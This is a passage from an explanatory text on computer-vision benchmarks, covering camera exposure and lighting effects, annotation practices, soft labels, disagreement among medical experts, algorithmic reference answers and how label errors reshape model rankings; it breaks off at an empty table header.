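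### Letting the model choose the exposure

A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting has a limited effect on how it looks. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed 1,000 of the pictures and photographed them under six lighting conditions. Under each condition, they again took 27 shots of each print with manual settings and five with auto-exposure. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

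They used both datasets to test a method called Lens, which photographs the scene at several settings, runs the model on each photograph and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. If $x_s$ is the photograph taken at setting $s$, Lens chooses

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s\ \max_k\ p_k(x_s).$$

This requires no labels or retraining. Trying all 27 settings takes 2.4 seconds per scene. A version restricted to short exposures takes as little as 0.16 seconds but is less accurate on the printed pictures. The table gives averages over 12 models, with all 27 settings available.

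| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best single setting for everything, chosen in hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Best setting for each picture and model, chosen in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both datasets. On the printed pictures, though, one fixed setting did nearly as well as Lens. Most of the gain there came from not using auto exposure, and adapting to each scene added little.

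Baek and colleagues give some more direct evidence that models and people do best with different pictures. Under three of the lighting conditions, the photographs that Lens chose for a version of ResNet-50 could be hard for people to make out, yet the model got 64 to 67 percent of them right. It got only 20 to 49 percent right with auto exposure or with settings meant to suit people.

### A re-test with new prints

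In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) checked whether the advantage of Lens depended on how the printed pictures were made. They reprinted 20 randomly chosen pictures from the 1,000 source pictures and photographed them under five light levels, with the same 27 manual settings. They varied only the size of the print and the camera's zoom.

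In the first set-up, each pixel of the source picture was printed as one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a typical picture 500 pixels wide was only about 2 centimetres across on a white page. Yuan and colleagues considered this the closest match to the original procedure, which its makers had not fully described. They also tested the same 12 models on the released photographs of those 20 pictures.

| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting for each picture and model |
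|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Print 13 cm wide | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Print 13 cm wide, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

On average, Lens was 20.6 points ahead on the released photographs and 0.6 to 1.6 points behind in the four new set-ups. With only 20 pictures, a gap that small is best treated as a tie. Lens still helped EfficientNet-B0, the smallest model, by 2 to 9 points in every new set-up, which the averages don't show.

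Making the print larger raised accuracy with auto exposure from 54 to 86 percent, even though the source pictures, lamp and camera stayed the same. All 12 models improved. A low score on this kind of test may therefore be due as much to a tiny, grainy print as to the lighting.

Yuan and colleagues list four possible reasons why auto exposure did so badly in the released photographs: poor printing or focus, how the camera measured light, the lighting itself, and differences between cameras. The first two rows of the table differ by more than 25 points for auto exposure, but by less than 5 in each of the other three columns. Poor printing should have lowered the results in every column, so the problem probably lies in how the original camera set its exposure.

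The camera may have set its exposure for a large white page and left the small picture in the middle too dark. The released auto-exposure shots do look dark. But the page can't be the whole explanation, because auto exposure adequately exposed the small prints in the re-test, which were also on white pages. Determining the cause would require the original uncropped photographs. Until the cause is known, any large gain over auto exposure on ImageNet-ES Diverse, including the one Im and colleagues report for their own method, is hard to interpret.

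Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, lit from the front, from behind or by reflected light. Models scored an average of 62.5 percent with auto exposure and 51.4 percent with Lens. With only 12 scenes, each one accounts for 8.3 points of a model's score. Lens also chose from 288 settings, which gave it many more chances to pick a photograph on which the model was confident but wrong.

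They still see potential in choosing the exposure for each scene, because using the best setting for each picture and model scored far above everything else. Some of that lead is luck. A model with only a 5 percent chance of being right on each photograph, independently of the others, would get at least one of 27 right 75 percent of the time. Photographs of the same scene aren't independent, but the last column surely overstates what a real method could achieve.

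### Traces of the camera

Cameras also leave marks that people can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 vision models pick up these marks. They covered the central 95 percent of each picture to hide its subject, then trained simple classifiers to identify the camera's maker from each model's output. Random guessing among the nine makers would be right 11 percent of the time. For many of the models trained on captioned pictures, the classifiers were right more than 25 percent of the time.

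They then photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, a model had to find the other camera's photograph of the same subject among pictures of other things. Some models were nearly perfect when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the correct match, but their accuracy fell below 85 percent when the pictures came from the same type as the given photograph. If most pictures of one class come from phones, a model can therefore use the camera type as a shortcut, much as it can use a hospital's scanner.

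### Brightness in photographs of faces

Lighting can also affect some groups of people more than others. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that even in photographs taken under controlled conditions, African Americans' faces were darker on average than Caucasians', though the ranges overlapped a great deal. Pairs of very dark or very bright faces produced more false matches, in which the system mistakes two different people for the same person.

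In *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues used a face matcher to score the similarity of pairs of police photographs of the same woman. Scores were higher for African American women than for Caucasian women. At least a fifth of the photographs of Caucasian women were clearly overexposed, with large, nearly white areas that hid facial detail. When the researchers kept only the 1,000 pairs per group whose two photographs were closest in brightness, the gap shrank by 47 percent, and average scores rose in both groups. With 10,000 pairs per group, it shrank by 24 percent. This suggests that lighting causes part of the gap. But the researchers selected existing pairs instead of varying the lighting themselves, and photographs of similar brightness may also be alike in other ways, for instance because the police took them close together in time.

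Exposure can distort the skin-tone labels that auditors use to look for such gaps. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) notes that overexposure may make dark skin look lighter and shift its rating by one or two steps on the usual six-step scale. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) recommends correcting the colours first, which is possible for police photographs because they have a standard grey background. Web photographs rarely have a comparable colour reference.

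### FHIBE

One solution is to ask the people in the pictures to describe themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. All of them consented, were paid, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. FHIBE also records the lighting, weather, scene and camera, and covers 785 camera models. An earlier dataset with consent, Casual Conversations v2, covers more people (5,567) and includes how each video was recorded, but it mostly shows heads and shoulders indoors, and annotators judged the skin tone.

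Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and outlining people. The groups that models handled best more often included people who were younger, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, while the groups they handled worst more often included people who were older, had darker skin or were of African ancestry. There were many exceptions. One face detector did worst on a group of light-skinned men of African ancestry, and another did best on a group of light-skinned women of African ancestry.

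The extra labels are most useful when datasets disagree. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset collected without consent. Xiang and colleagues found that the accuracy of one detector, Faster R-CNN, depended on how much of the body was visible. Among pictures with most of the body in view, skin tone made no statistically significant difference. A real difference can also be harder to detect in a smaller set of pictures, but an auditor who had recorded only skin tone could not have checked whether body visibility mattered.

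FHIBE can't show how well a detector finds people in near darkness. Its rules required each photograph to be clear enough for annotators to mark points on the face, and allowed motion blur only if the person was moving.

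## Who or what supplies the labels

The people in FHIBE's photographs labelled themselves, which works for things they know, such as their pronouns. It doesn't work for a mole that may be cancerous, or for a passing vehicle that may be a van or a truck. Developers get such labels from hired annotators, medical experts, later events, instruments, algorithms or other vision models. Each source introduces its own kinds of error.

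### Written rules and example pictures

Hired annotators work from instructions. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested how much the form of those instructions matters. They had 864 people outline medical instruments in 14,040 pictures taken during surgery. Of the annotators, 156 worked for four labelling companies and 708 were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each picture went to annotators with one of three sets of instructions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with example pictures.

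To measure quality, they used the *Dice score*. If $A$ is the region an annotator outlined and $B$ the reference region, the score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

A perfect outline scores 1. An outline that misses the instrument completely scores 0, which Rädsch and colleagues counted as a severe error.

The longer text made almost no difference, although most professional annotators had said in a survey that detailed descriptions help. Adding pictures to the longer text reduced severe errors at all four companies and on Mechanical Turk, by a median of 33.9 percent. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those that were badly lit or showed crossed instruments. The pictures didn't make annotators' outlines more accurate once they had found an instrument, so they apparently helped annotators recognise what to outline. Nobody tested the short text with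 pictures, a combination that might have worked just as well.

The choice of annotators mattered too, and the companies outscored the crowd workers with every set of instructions. With the short text, the median Dice score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the crowd workers (an intersection over union of about 0.87 and 0.50). Adding example pictures raised the crowd workers' median score by 20 percent. Laypeople can learn this task, so the results are weak evidence about labels that require a diagnosis.

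Users of a dataset often can't find out what its annotators were told to do. Rädsch and colleagues checked two years of competitions registered with the largest international society for medical image analysis, and 76 percent had not reported their labelling instructions.

### Who decides what a label means

When instructions are unclear, annotators have to ask somebody or guess. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at labelling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In Buenos Aires, annotators took their questions to a reviewer, who could pass them on to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client, who made the final decision. One reviewer remembered being entirely sure of an interpretation, then concluding "I had been wrong all along" when the client rejected it.

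In one project, a prospective client wanted the Buenos Aires team to count and classify the vehicles in video from a gas station, and let the team choose the classes. The team started with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they watched. They weren't sure whether an SUV counted as a car or whether ambulances needed their own class. The quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. She also expected the client to refuse to pay for a second person to check the counts.

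In Sofia, a client instructed annotators to sort faces into seven groups: "Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino, Afroamerican". The annotators found this easy, and the project manager couldn't remember anyone asking a question. Such labels may be very consistent, but the annotators had only the faces to judge from. When annotators all follow one client's rules, their agreement mainly measures how well they follow those rules.

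Miceli and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too much attention to annotators' personal biases and too little to the people who instruct them. Their evidence supports this for the two companies they visited. But a client usually knows best what a system is for, and the annotators preferred clear instructions, so this doesn't mean that clients should have less say.

Researchers who build a public benchmark have to agree on such rules among themselves. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) followed a project in which almost a thousand people wore cameras during their daily activities. The organisers took their list of activities from an American government survey, which counts cooking breakfast as a household activity rather than childcare. The list didn't fit everyone's life, so staff discussed with each participant what to record, and sometimes accepted activities that weren't on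 it, such as rock climbing.

Two workers then described each five-minute piece of video in short sentences such as "#C is slicing an apple", where "#C" is the person wearing the camera. The guidelines also defined when an action starts. Slicing an apple begins when the person picks up the knife and the apple, so a model that detects the action only at the first cut is late by this standard. The whole job produced about four million sentences and, by the organisers' estimate, took nearly 30 years of work.

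The rules left out what people intended or felt. A model trained on these sentences can learn to recognise slicing, but not whether the person is making a pie or feeding a child. That was reasonable for the organisers, who wanted to test how well models recognise actions, but it makes the labels much less useful for an assistant that must work out what its user is trying to do.

### Six votes to five

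The gas station team had separate classes for vans and trucks, and some vehicles could pass for either. Suppose six of eleven annotators call one of these vehicles a van and five call it a truck. Under majority voting, the dataset records only "van". A classifier that answers "truck" is then marked wrong, just like one that answers "motorcycle". A soft label would instead record 0.55 for "van" and 0.45 for "truck".

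Majority voting is good at removing scattered mistakes. If each annotator is right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven is right 92 percent of the time. Voting works much less well when annotators are closely split on what to call a vehicle. If six in eleven of all possible annotators would call it a van and the rest would call it a truck, a new panel of eleven would choose "truck" 38 percent of the time.

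The type of label also affects which classifier looks better. Suppose one classifier gives "van" a probability of 0.55 and "truck" 0.45, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Both predict "van", so they have the same top-1 accuracy. The table shows their cross-entropy, where lower is better.

| Classifier's probabilities | Scored against "van" alone | Scored against the soft label |
|---|---|---|
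| Van 0.55, truck 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Van 0.99, truck 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.10 |

The hard label favours the classifier that is almost certain about a vehicle on which people are nearly evenly split.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested whether soft labels also help in training. They used the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Crowd workers made 511,400 judgements, about 51 per picture, which form the dataset CIFAR-10H. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the resulting soft labels and, for comparison, on the usual single labels for the same pictures.

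| Test pictures | Trained on single labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| The 50,000 other pictures in CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Less similar ImageNet pictures, such as zebras for "horse" | 49.4% | 51.4% |

The gains were small, but every network improved on every test set. The networks trained on soft labels were also far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. The difference matters if a person has to decide when to double-check an answer.

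Soft labels are expensive, though. With one judgement per picture, the same budget would have labelled about 50 times as many pictures, and the experiment doesn't show which is the better use of the money. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree more about such small pictures, so sharper photographs would probably give a network less disagreement to learn from.

Researchers have since used soft labels for other tasks, as Penquitt and colleagues did for object detection. *The problem with the ‘truth’* proposes them for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. If three radiologists read a sign on an ultrasound scan differently, the label would record the share who gave each answer. With three votes, a share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is a very rough estimate of what radiologists in general would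 say.

### Mistakes and real ambiguity

A soft label includes careless votes as well as careful ones. If one annotator in eleven says "truck", that person may have noticed something the others missed or may have clicked the wrong button. Högberg and colleagues point out that inattention and lack of expertise cause some disagreement, but that people can also disagree because a concept is ambiguous, several answers are correct, or their cultures differ.

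Asking the annotators again often shows which of these is the cause, though the votes alone don't. Disagreement is probably error if it disappears when annotators get better instructions or more time. Most of the severe errors that example pictures prevented in the surgical study must have been of this kind. If careful annotators keep disagreeing, and each gives the same answer a week later, the ambiguity is probably real.

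A label can be ambiguous because the classes are poorly defined or the picture shows too little. If six annotators go by the vehicle's size and five by whether it has a separate cargo box, the client can settle the disagreement with a definition, which makes one of the two answers a mistake. If the vehicle is half hidden behind a fuel pump, a definition won't help, and 0.55 is a fair record of what people can tell from the picture.

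### Experts who disagree

For medical images, the labels usually come from specialists. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months spent in the radiology department of a large American hospital in 2019, while its managers evaluated five AI tools. The tools' makers had reported high accuracy, usually as an *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case labelled as diseased than to one labelled as healthy. An AUC of 1 means that the tool separates the two labelled groups perfectly, even if some of the labels are wrong.

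Before buying anything, the managers tested the tools on the hospital's own cases, using reference answers that came mostly from their own radiologists.

| Tool | The hospital's reference |
|---|---|
| Estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray | Average of two senior radiologists' answers |
| Sorts chest X-rays by urgency | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Outlines brain tumours | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines |
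| Two tools that look for breast cancer | One radiologist's judgement, plus a three-month follow-up or tissue results for some patients |

None of the five tools met expectations. The brain tumour tool clearly failed, since its outlines included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The bone age results are harder to interpret. Radiologists estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with pictures in an atlas, but hospitals use different atlases, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. A tool trained on one hospital's estimates could therefore disagree with another hospital's radiologists without either being wrong. The managers also changed the chest tool's reference standard, counting an enlarged heart as "normal" so that those patients would not move up the queue.

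Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the tools had learned experts' answers but not how experts reach them. The breast ultrasound tool, for instance, received only two regions that a physician had marked, while radiologists compare ultrasound with mammograms and other tests. This difference probably explains some of the poor results. Different scanners, patients and standards could explain others, and the study could not separate these causes.

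Studies of skin disease show how much agreement among experts affects a score. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) compared an AI system with dermatologists on two sets of cases. It used the leading diagnosis from a panel of three other experts as the reference, and counted an answer as correct if that diagnosis was among the first three given. The table shows the results by how far the panel agreed.

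| Panel | AI, larger set | Dermatologists, larger set | AI, smaller set | Dermatologists, smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 81.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% | 94.9% |
| Two of three agreed | 74.6% | 74.6% | 75.7% | 87.3% |
| All disagreed | 63.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 72.9% |

In the larger set, the dermatologists were ten points ahead of the AI when the panel agreed, and level with it when the panel didn't. The tie on disputed cases is weak evidence that the AI was as good as a dermatologist, because when three specialists give three different diagnoses, the reference may well be wrong, and a dermatologist who is right then gets no credit. In the smaller set, the dermatologists stayed ahead even on disputed cases, so those references evidently still carried some information.

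*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who answers at random. In the van example, an annotator as competent as the eleven on the panel has a 55 percent chance of matching their majority answer, while a coin toss between "van" and "truck" has a 50 percent chance. If the panel had split ten to one, the annotator's chance would be 91 percent and the coin toss would still have a 50 percent chance.

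One way to handle uncertain labels is to include the uncertainty in the score. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) start from dermatologists' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for each case. They use a statistical model to draw many plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions, rather than merging the lists into one answer. They then score the AI against each draw and average the results.

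Suppose eczema is the most likely condition in 60 of 100 draws and psoriasis in the other 40. An AI that answers "eczema" would score 0.6 under this method instead of 1 under the usual one, and an AI that answers "psoriasis" would score 0.4 instead of 0. A reasonably good system matches the leading diagnosis more often than not, so its average usually falls. Stutz and colleagues found that much of their dataset was significantly uncertain and that the usual method severely overestimated performance, with some scores changing by several percentage points.

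This kind of method requires each expert's separate answers, which datasets don't always keep. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used SCIN, a public collection of photographs that patients took of their own skin. Three dermatologists had reviewed each case in the study, but the public version merges their diagnoses into a single list. The researchers had to use the confidence ratings to infer which diagnoses came from which dermatologist. Each dermatologist listed diagnoses from most to least confident, so a rise in confidence suggests that the next dermatologist's answers have begun. This fails if the next dermatologist starts with a low rating.

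### Waiting for the outcome

For some questions, later outcomes provide better labels than a panel's judgment. A woman whose mammogram looked clear may be diagnosed with breast cancer a year later, before her next screening. Doctors call this an *interval cancer*. Counting interval cancers reveals some of the cancers that everyone missed at the time, and that a panel looking at the same mammograms could also miss.

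Gommers and colleagues used this kind of reference in a Swedish randomised trial, published in The Lancet in January 2026, with about 106,000 women. The trial compared radiologists who used AI with pairs of radiologists who didn't. If screening finds $S$ cancers and $I$ interval cancers follow, the share found at screening is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{S}{S+I}.$$

Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

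The number of interval cancers matters more than the sensitivity. Suppose two groups of equal size each have 100 interval cancers, but screening finds 300 cancers in one and 400 in the other. Sensitivity is 75 percent in the first group and 80 percent in the second, although screening missed cancer in the same number of women in both. The extra 100 might be dangerous tumours that doctors caught early, or slow ones that would never have caused harm. The Swedish trial is good evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it reduces the number of interval cancers.

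Labels based on outcomes can also be incomplete. Doctors take a tissue sample only if something looks suspicious. If an AI tool flags a tumour that the radiologist thought harmless, nobody may take a sample, and the dataset records the woman as healthy. The tool's correct answer then counts as a false alarm, at least until the cancer is found. The American hospital's three-month follow-up was probably too short to catch many such cases. An interval cancer may also be a fast-growing one that appeared after the screening, in which case neither the radiologist nor the tool made a mistake.

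For other diseases, even the stronger tests conflict. According to *The problem with the ‘truth’*, scans, surgeons' reports and tissue results for endometriosis often differ. A developer who picks one as the reference is also deciding to count the others as wrong wherever they differ from it.

### Instruments and algorithms

Even when an instrument supplies the labels, somebody has to decide what to measure with it. Researchers who study which parts of a picture draw attention can record viewers' eye movements with a camera. A cheaper method, which works over the web with thousands of people, is to show a blurred picture that becomes sharp around the mouse pointer and record where viewers move the pointer. But people move a mouse more slowly and deliberately than their eyes, so the record may miss quick glances and favour things people decided to inspect. A model that predicts mouse movements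 well therefore isn't necessarily as good at predicting where people look.

Some reference answers come from an algorithm because people can't supply them. *Camera re-localisation*, which robots and augmented-reality headsets need, means working out from one picture where the camera was and which way it pointed. Nobody can judge this by eye to within a few centimetres. Brachmann, Humenberger and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limits of Pseudo Ground Truth in Visual Camera Re-localisation*, examined how the algorithm that computes the reference answers affects the results.

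They used 7Scenes, a dataset of seven small indoor scenes recorded with a camera that also measures distance. Its makers had computed the camera positions by fitting each new distance measurement to a 3D model of the room. Brachmann and colleagues computed a second set of positions with *structure from motion*, which uses only the ordinary pictures. It finds the same points, such as the corner of a poster, in many pictures, then adjusts the cameras and points until they fit together. Leaving out a safeguard against bad matches, it minimises

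$$\sum_{i,j} \big\lVert x_{ij} - \pi(R_i X_j + t_i) \big\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the place in picture $i$ where point $j$ appears, $X_j$ is the estimated position of that point in the room, $R_i$ and $t_i$ describe the camera's orientation and position, and $\pi$ projects the point onto the picture.

They then tested six methods against both references. A position counted as correct if it was within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees of the reference.

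| Method | Distance-based reference | Structure from motion |
|---|---|---|
| Active Search | 68.7% | 98.5% |
| DSAC*, with distance data | 94.7% | 95.3% |

Active Search, then almost ten years old, rose from last place to first. DSAC* with distance data fell from first to near the bottom, although its score hardly changed. Active Search matches the same kind of image features as the structure-from-motion software and also optimises how well points line up in the picture, so it tends to reproduce that software's small errors.

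Brachmann and colleagues couldn't determine which reference was right. The structure-from-motion positions made points line up better across pictures, while the original positions made the distance measurements line up better. Each reference did better on the measure that its own algorithm had optimised. The two differed by a few centimetres, about as much error as the test allowed.

They suggest publishing results against several references, or allowing a margin of error wide enough that the choice of reference doesn't matter. Both are sensible, but a test with a wider margin can't distinguish between very accurate methods.

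Structure from motion can also make large errors. In two scenes of another dataset, it merged different places that looked alike. *ImLoc* (2026) reports a similar problem in pictures of a building, where the reference gave nearly the same position to two cameras pointing at different parts of it. Some newer datasets add laser scans or motion-sensor data, which makes such mistakes less likely.

Computer graphics can supply exact camera positions because the programmer places the camera. But Brachmann and colleagues note that most synthetic scenes lacked the varied noise, lighting and reflections of real ones, which can make the task too easy. In that case, developers have exact positions for a task that differs from the one real scenes present.

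### Models as annotators

Developers increasingly let models do some of the labelling. ReImageNet's annotators saw suggestions from models, and SAM 3 trained a language model to check outlines. Letting a model label a whole dataset is a tempting next step because it costs far less than a panel of eleven people.

ReImageNet's scores suggest that GPT-5.4 on its own would mislabel more than a fifth of the pictures, and EVA-02 about 9 percent. But EVA-02 repeats many of the mistakes in ImageNet's original labels, so it would copy old errors into the new dataset.

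Using several models doesn't necessarily solve this. *From ABCD to AI* tested Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on pictures of skin lesions, and all three called the same 20 malignant lesions benign, 40 percent of the malignant lesions in the test. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure may be out of date, but voting still can't correct a mistake that every model makes. If these three had labelled the pictures, the dataset would record all 20 cancers as benign. A soft label that recorded the split in votes wouldn't help either, because the models agreed.

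A test with such labels also gives higher scores to models that make the same mistakes as the annotator. Suppose the annotator is a model that labels 1,000 lesions as benign or malignant and gets 100 of them wrong. Model A makes 80 mistakes, 8 of them on the mislabeled lesions. Model B makes 120 mistakes, 90 of them on the mislabeled lesions. Model A disagrees with the labels on 164 lesions (72 that were labeled correctly and 92 that were not), while Model B disagrees on only 40 (30 and 10), so Model B scores higher even though it makes more mistakes.

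| Model | Really correct | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model annotator | 90.0% | 100% |
| Model A | 92.0% | 83.6% |
| Model B | 88.0% | 96.0% |

Model A is the best of the three but ranks last. Model B's errors might be so similar to the annotator's because both come from the same company, or because Model B trained on the annotator's answers. This similarity gives Model B an advantage, which Active Search also had when structure from motion supplied the reference.

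People can catch this by having experts label a random sample of the lesions without seeing any model's answer. That would give a fair estimate of how often the annotator is wrong and show whether Model A really is worse than Model B. Checking only the lesions on which a model and the annotator disagree is not enough. Model B agrees with the annotator on 90 of the 100 wrong labels, so checking their disagreements would find only the other 10.

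## How errors in the reference labels change scores and rankings

In the skin lesion example, a tenth of the labels were wrong and the best of three models came last. The same error rate can also leave a ranking unchanged. The outcome depends on whether some models repeat the annotators' mistakes more than others do.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a benchmark has $K$ classes, and a careless annotator gives a share $\eta$ of the pictures a wrong label picked at random. If a model is right about a share $a$ of the pictures, its expected score is

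$$s = (1-\eta)\,a + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\,(1-a) = \left(1-\frac{K}{K-1}\,\eta\right)a + \frac{\eta}{K-1}.$$

The small term with $1-a$ accounts for cases where the model's wrong answer happens to match the wrong label. As long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, $s$ increases with $a$, so the models keep their order. With ten classes and 10 percent wrong labels, models that are right 95 and 90 percent of the time score 85.6 and 81.1 percent. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.4, so chance is slightly more likely to reverse their order on a small test set.

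*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves this result and extends it to label error rates that vary from picture to picture, provided those rates are uncorrelated with the model's accuracy. A model that is unusually good at recognizing snakes would violate that condition if annotators often mislabel snakes.

Most real errors have a pattern. People mistake a sidewinder for a Saharan horned viper, not for a toaster, and a model can learn the same mistake from its training labels. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test labels that are wrong. On those pictures, let $r$ be how often the model gives the correct answer and $m$ how often it repeats the wrong label. Its score then differs from its real accuracy by

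$$s - a = \varepsilon\,(m - r).$$

Since $m + r$ can't exceed 1, wrong labels can change the gap between two models by at most $2\varepsilon$. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a model that leads by more than 2 points would still lead with correct labels. In ImageNet-1k, more than 11 percent are wrong, so the limit is over 22 points, which is too large to show which model is better. To find out, researchers have to correct the labels and score the models again.

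### Checking ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. Having people check every label would have cost too much, so they used a method called *confident learning* to pick out suspicious ones:

1. A classifier that had not trained on an item's test label gave a probability for each class.
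2. From these probabilities, they estimated how often each class was recorded as each other class, and so how many labels were wrong in total.
3. They flagged that number of items, starting with those where the recorded label's probability fell furthest below that of another class.
4. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item and chose the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, the item counted as an error.

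The table shows the six image datasets. QuickDraw has 50 million sketches, too many to check in full, so workers saw a sample of 2,500 flagged sketches.

| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed by workers | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet-1k (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
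| QuickDraw | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 | 10.12% |

The average label error rate across all ten test sets was 3.3 percent. Even MNIST's very low rate can affect how the best methods rank, because they now make only about 13 mistakes on its 10,000 test digits. A method that read every digit correctly could therefore rank below one that matched a few of the wrong labels.

These figures miss errors that the classifier didn't flag. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found a problem with 16 percent of them, so Northcutt and colleagues put the real share for ImageNet closer to 20 percent. But they also count a label as an error if the picture shows both the recorded class and the suggested one. Without those cases, the experts' figures imply that about 9 percent of the labels are wrong, not far from the 12 percent in ReImageNet.

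### A ranking turned upside down

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet classifiers on the old and corrected labels. Across the whole test set, the ranking was largely unchanged, but it nearly reversed on the 1,428 pictures where most workers preferred the suggested class. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network that matched the old labels best, fell from 1st to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to 1st.

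They suggest that large models are better at learning the patterns in annotators' mistakes. This is plausible, but the way they chose the pictures exaggerates the effect. No model can match both the old and the new label on these pictures, so models that do best on one set of labels tend to do badly on the other. The suggested classes also came from a ResNet-50 network, which probably helped ResNet-50 (up from 20th to 2nd) and the smaller ResNet-18.

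ReImageNet allows a fairer check because its annotators labelled every picture, whether or not a model's prediction had differed from the old label. In tests by Volkov and colleagues, the four models that use ImageNet's labels scored between 35.6 and 36.7 percent on pictures whose only valid label differs from the old one. EVA-02, the strongest of the four overall, came last, but by only about a point. None of the four was as small as ResNet-18, so the check can't rule out a larger difference between small and large networks.

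Northcutt and colleagues also estimated how many errors it would take to change the ranking on a whole test set. They simulated higher error rates by removing correctly labelled pictures at random. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the share of originally mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9 to 9 percent. The simulation reuses the same 1,428 mislabelled pictures, so it applies only to datasets with errors of the same kind.

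### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong labels

When models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the pictures that models still get wrong. This selection can also pick up mislabeled pictures, because a model's correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how many wrong labels get through this way.

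Guo screened ImageNet-1k's validation pictures in various ways and used ReImageNet to decide which original labels were wrong. Excluding the 2 percent of pictures that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, 11.1 percent of all labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 supervised classifiers missed, 61 percent of the labels were wrong.

Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels in the full set, $f$ the share of all pictures that survive the screen, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled pictures that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is

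$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.111$, $f = 0.038$ and $\theta = 0.61$, $c \approx 0.21$, so about 21 percent of the wrongly labelled pictures survive, compared with 1.7 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, 111 have wrong labels, and about 23 of these survive. About 15 of the 889 correctly labelled pictures also survive, so about 23 of the 38 survivors have wrong labels.

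The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation.

| Pictures kept | Share of all pictures | Wrong labels among them | Wrongly labelled pictures that survive | Correctly labelled pictures that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
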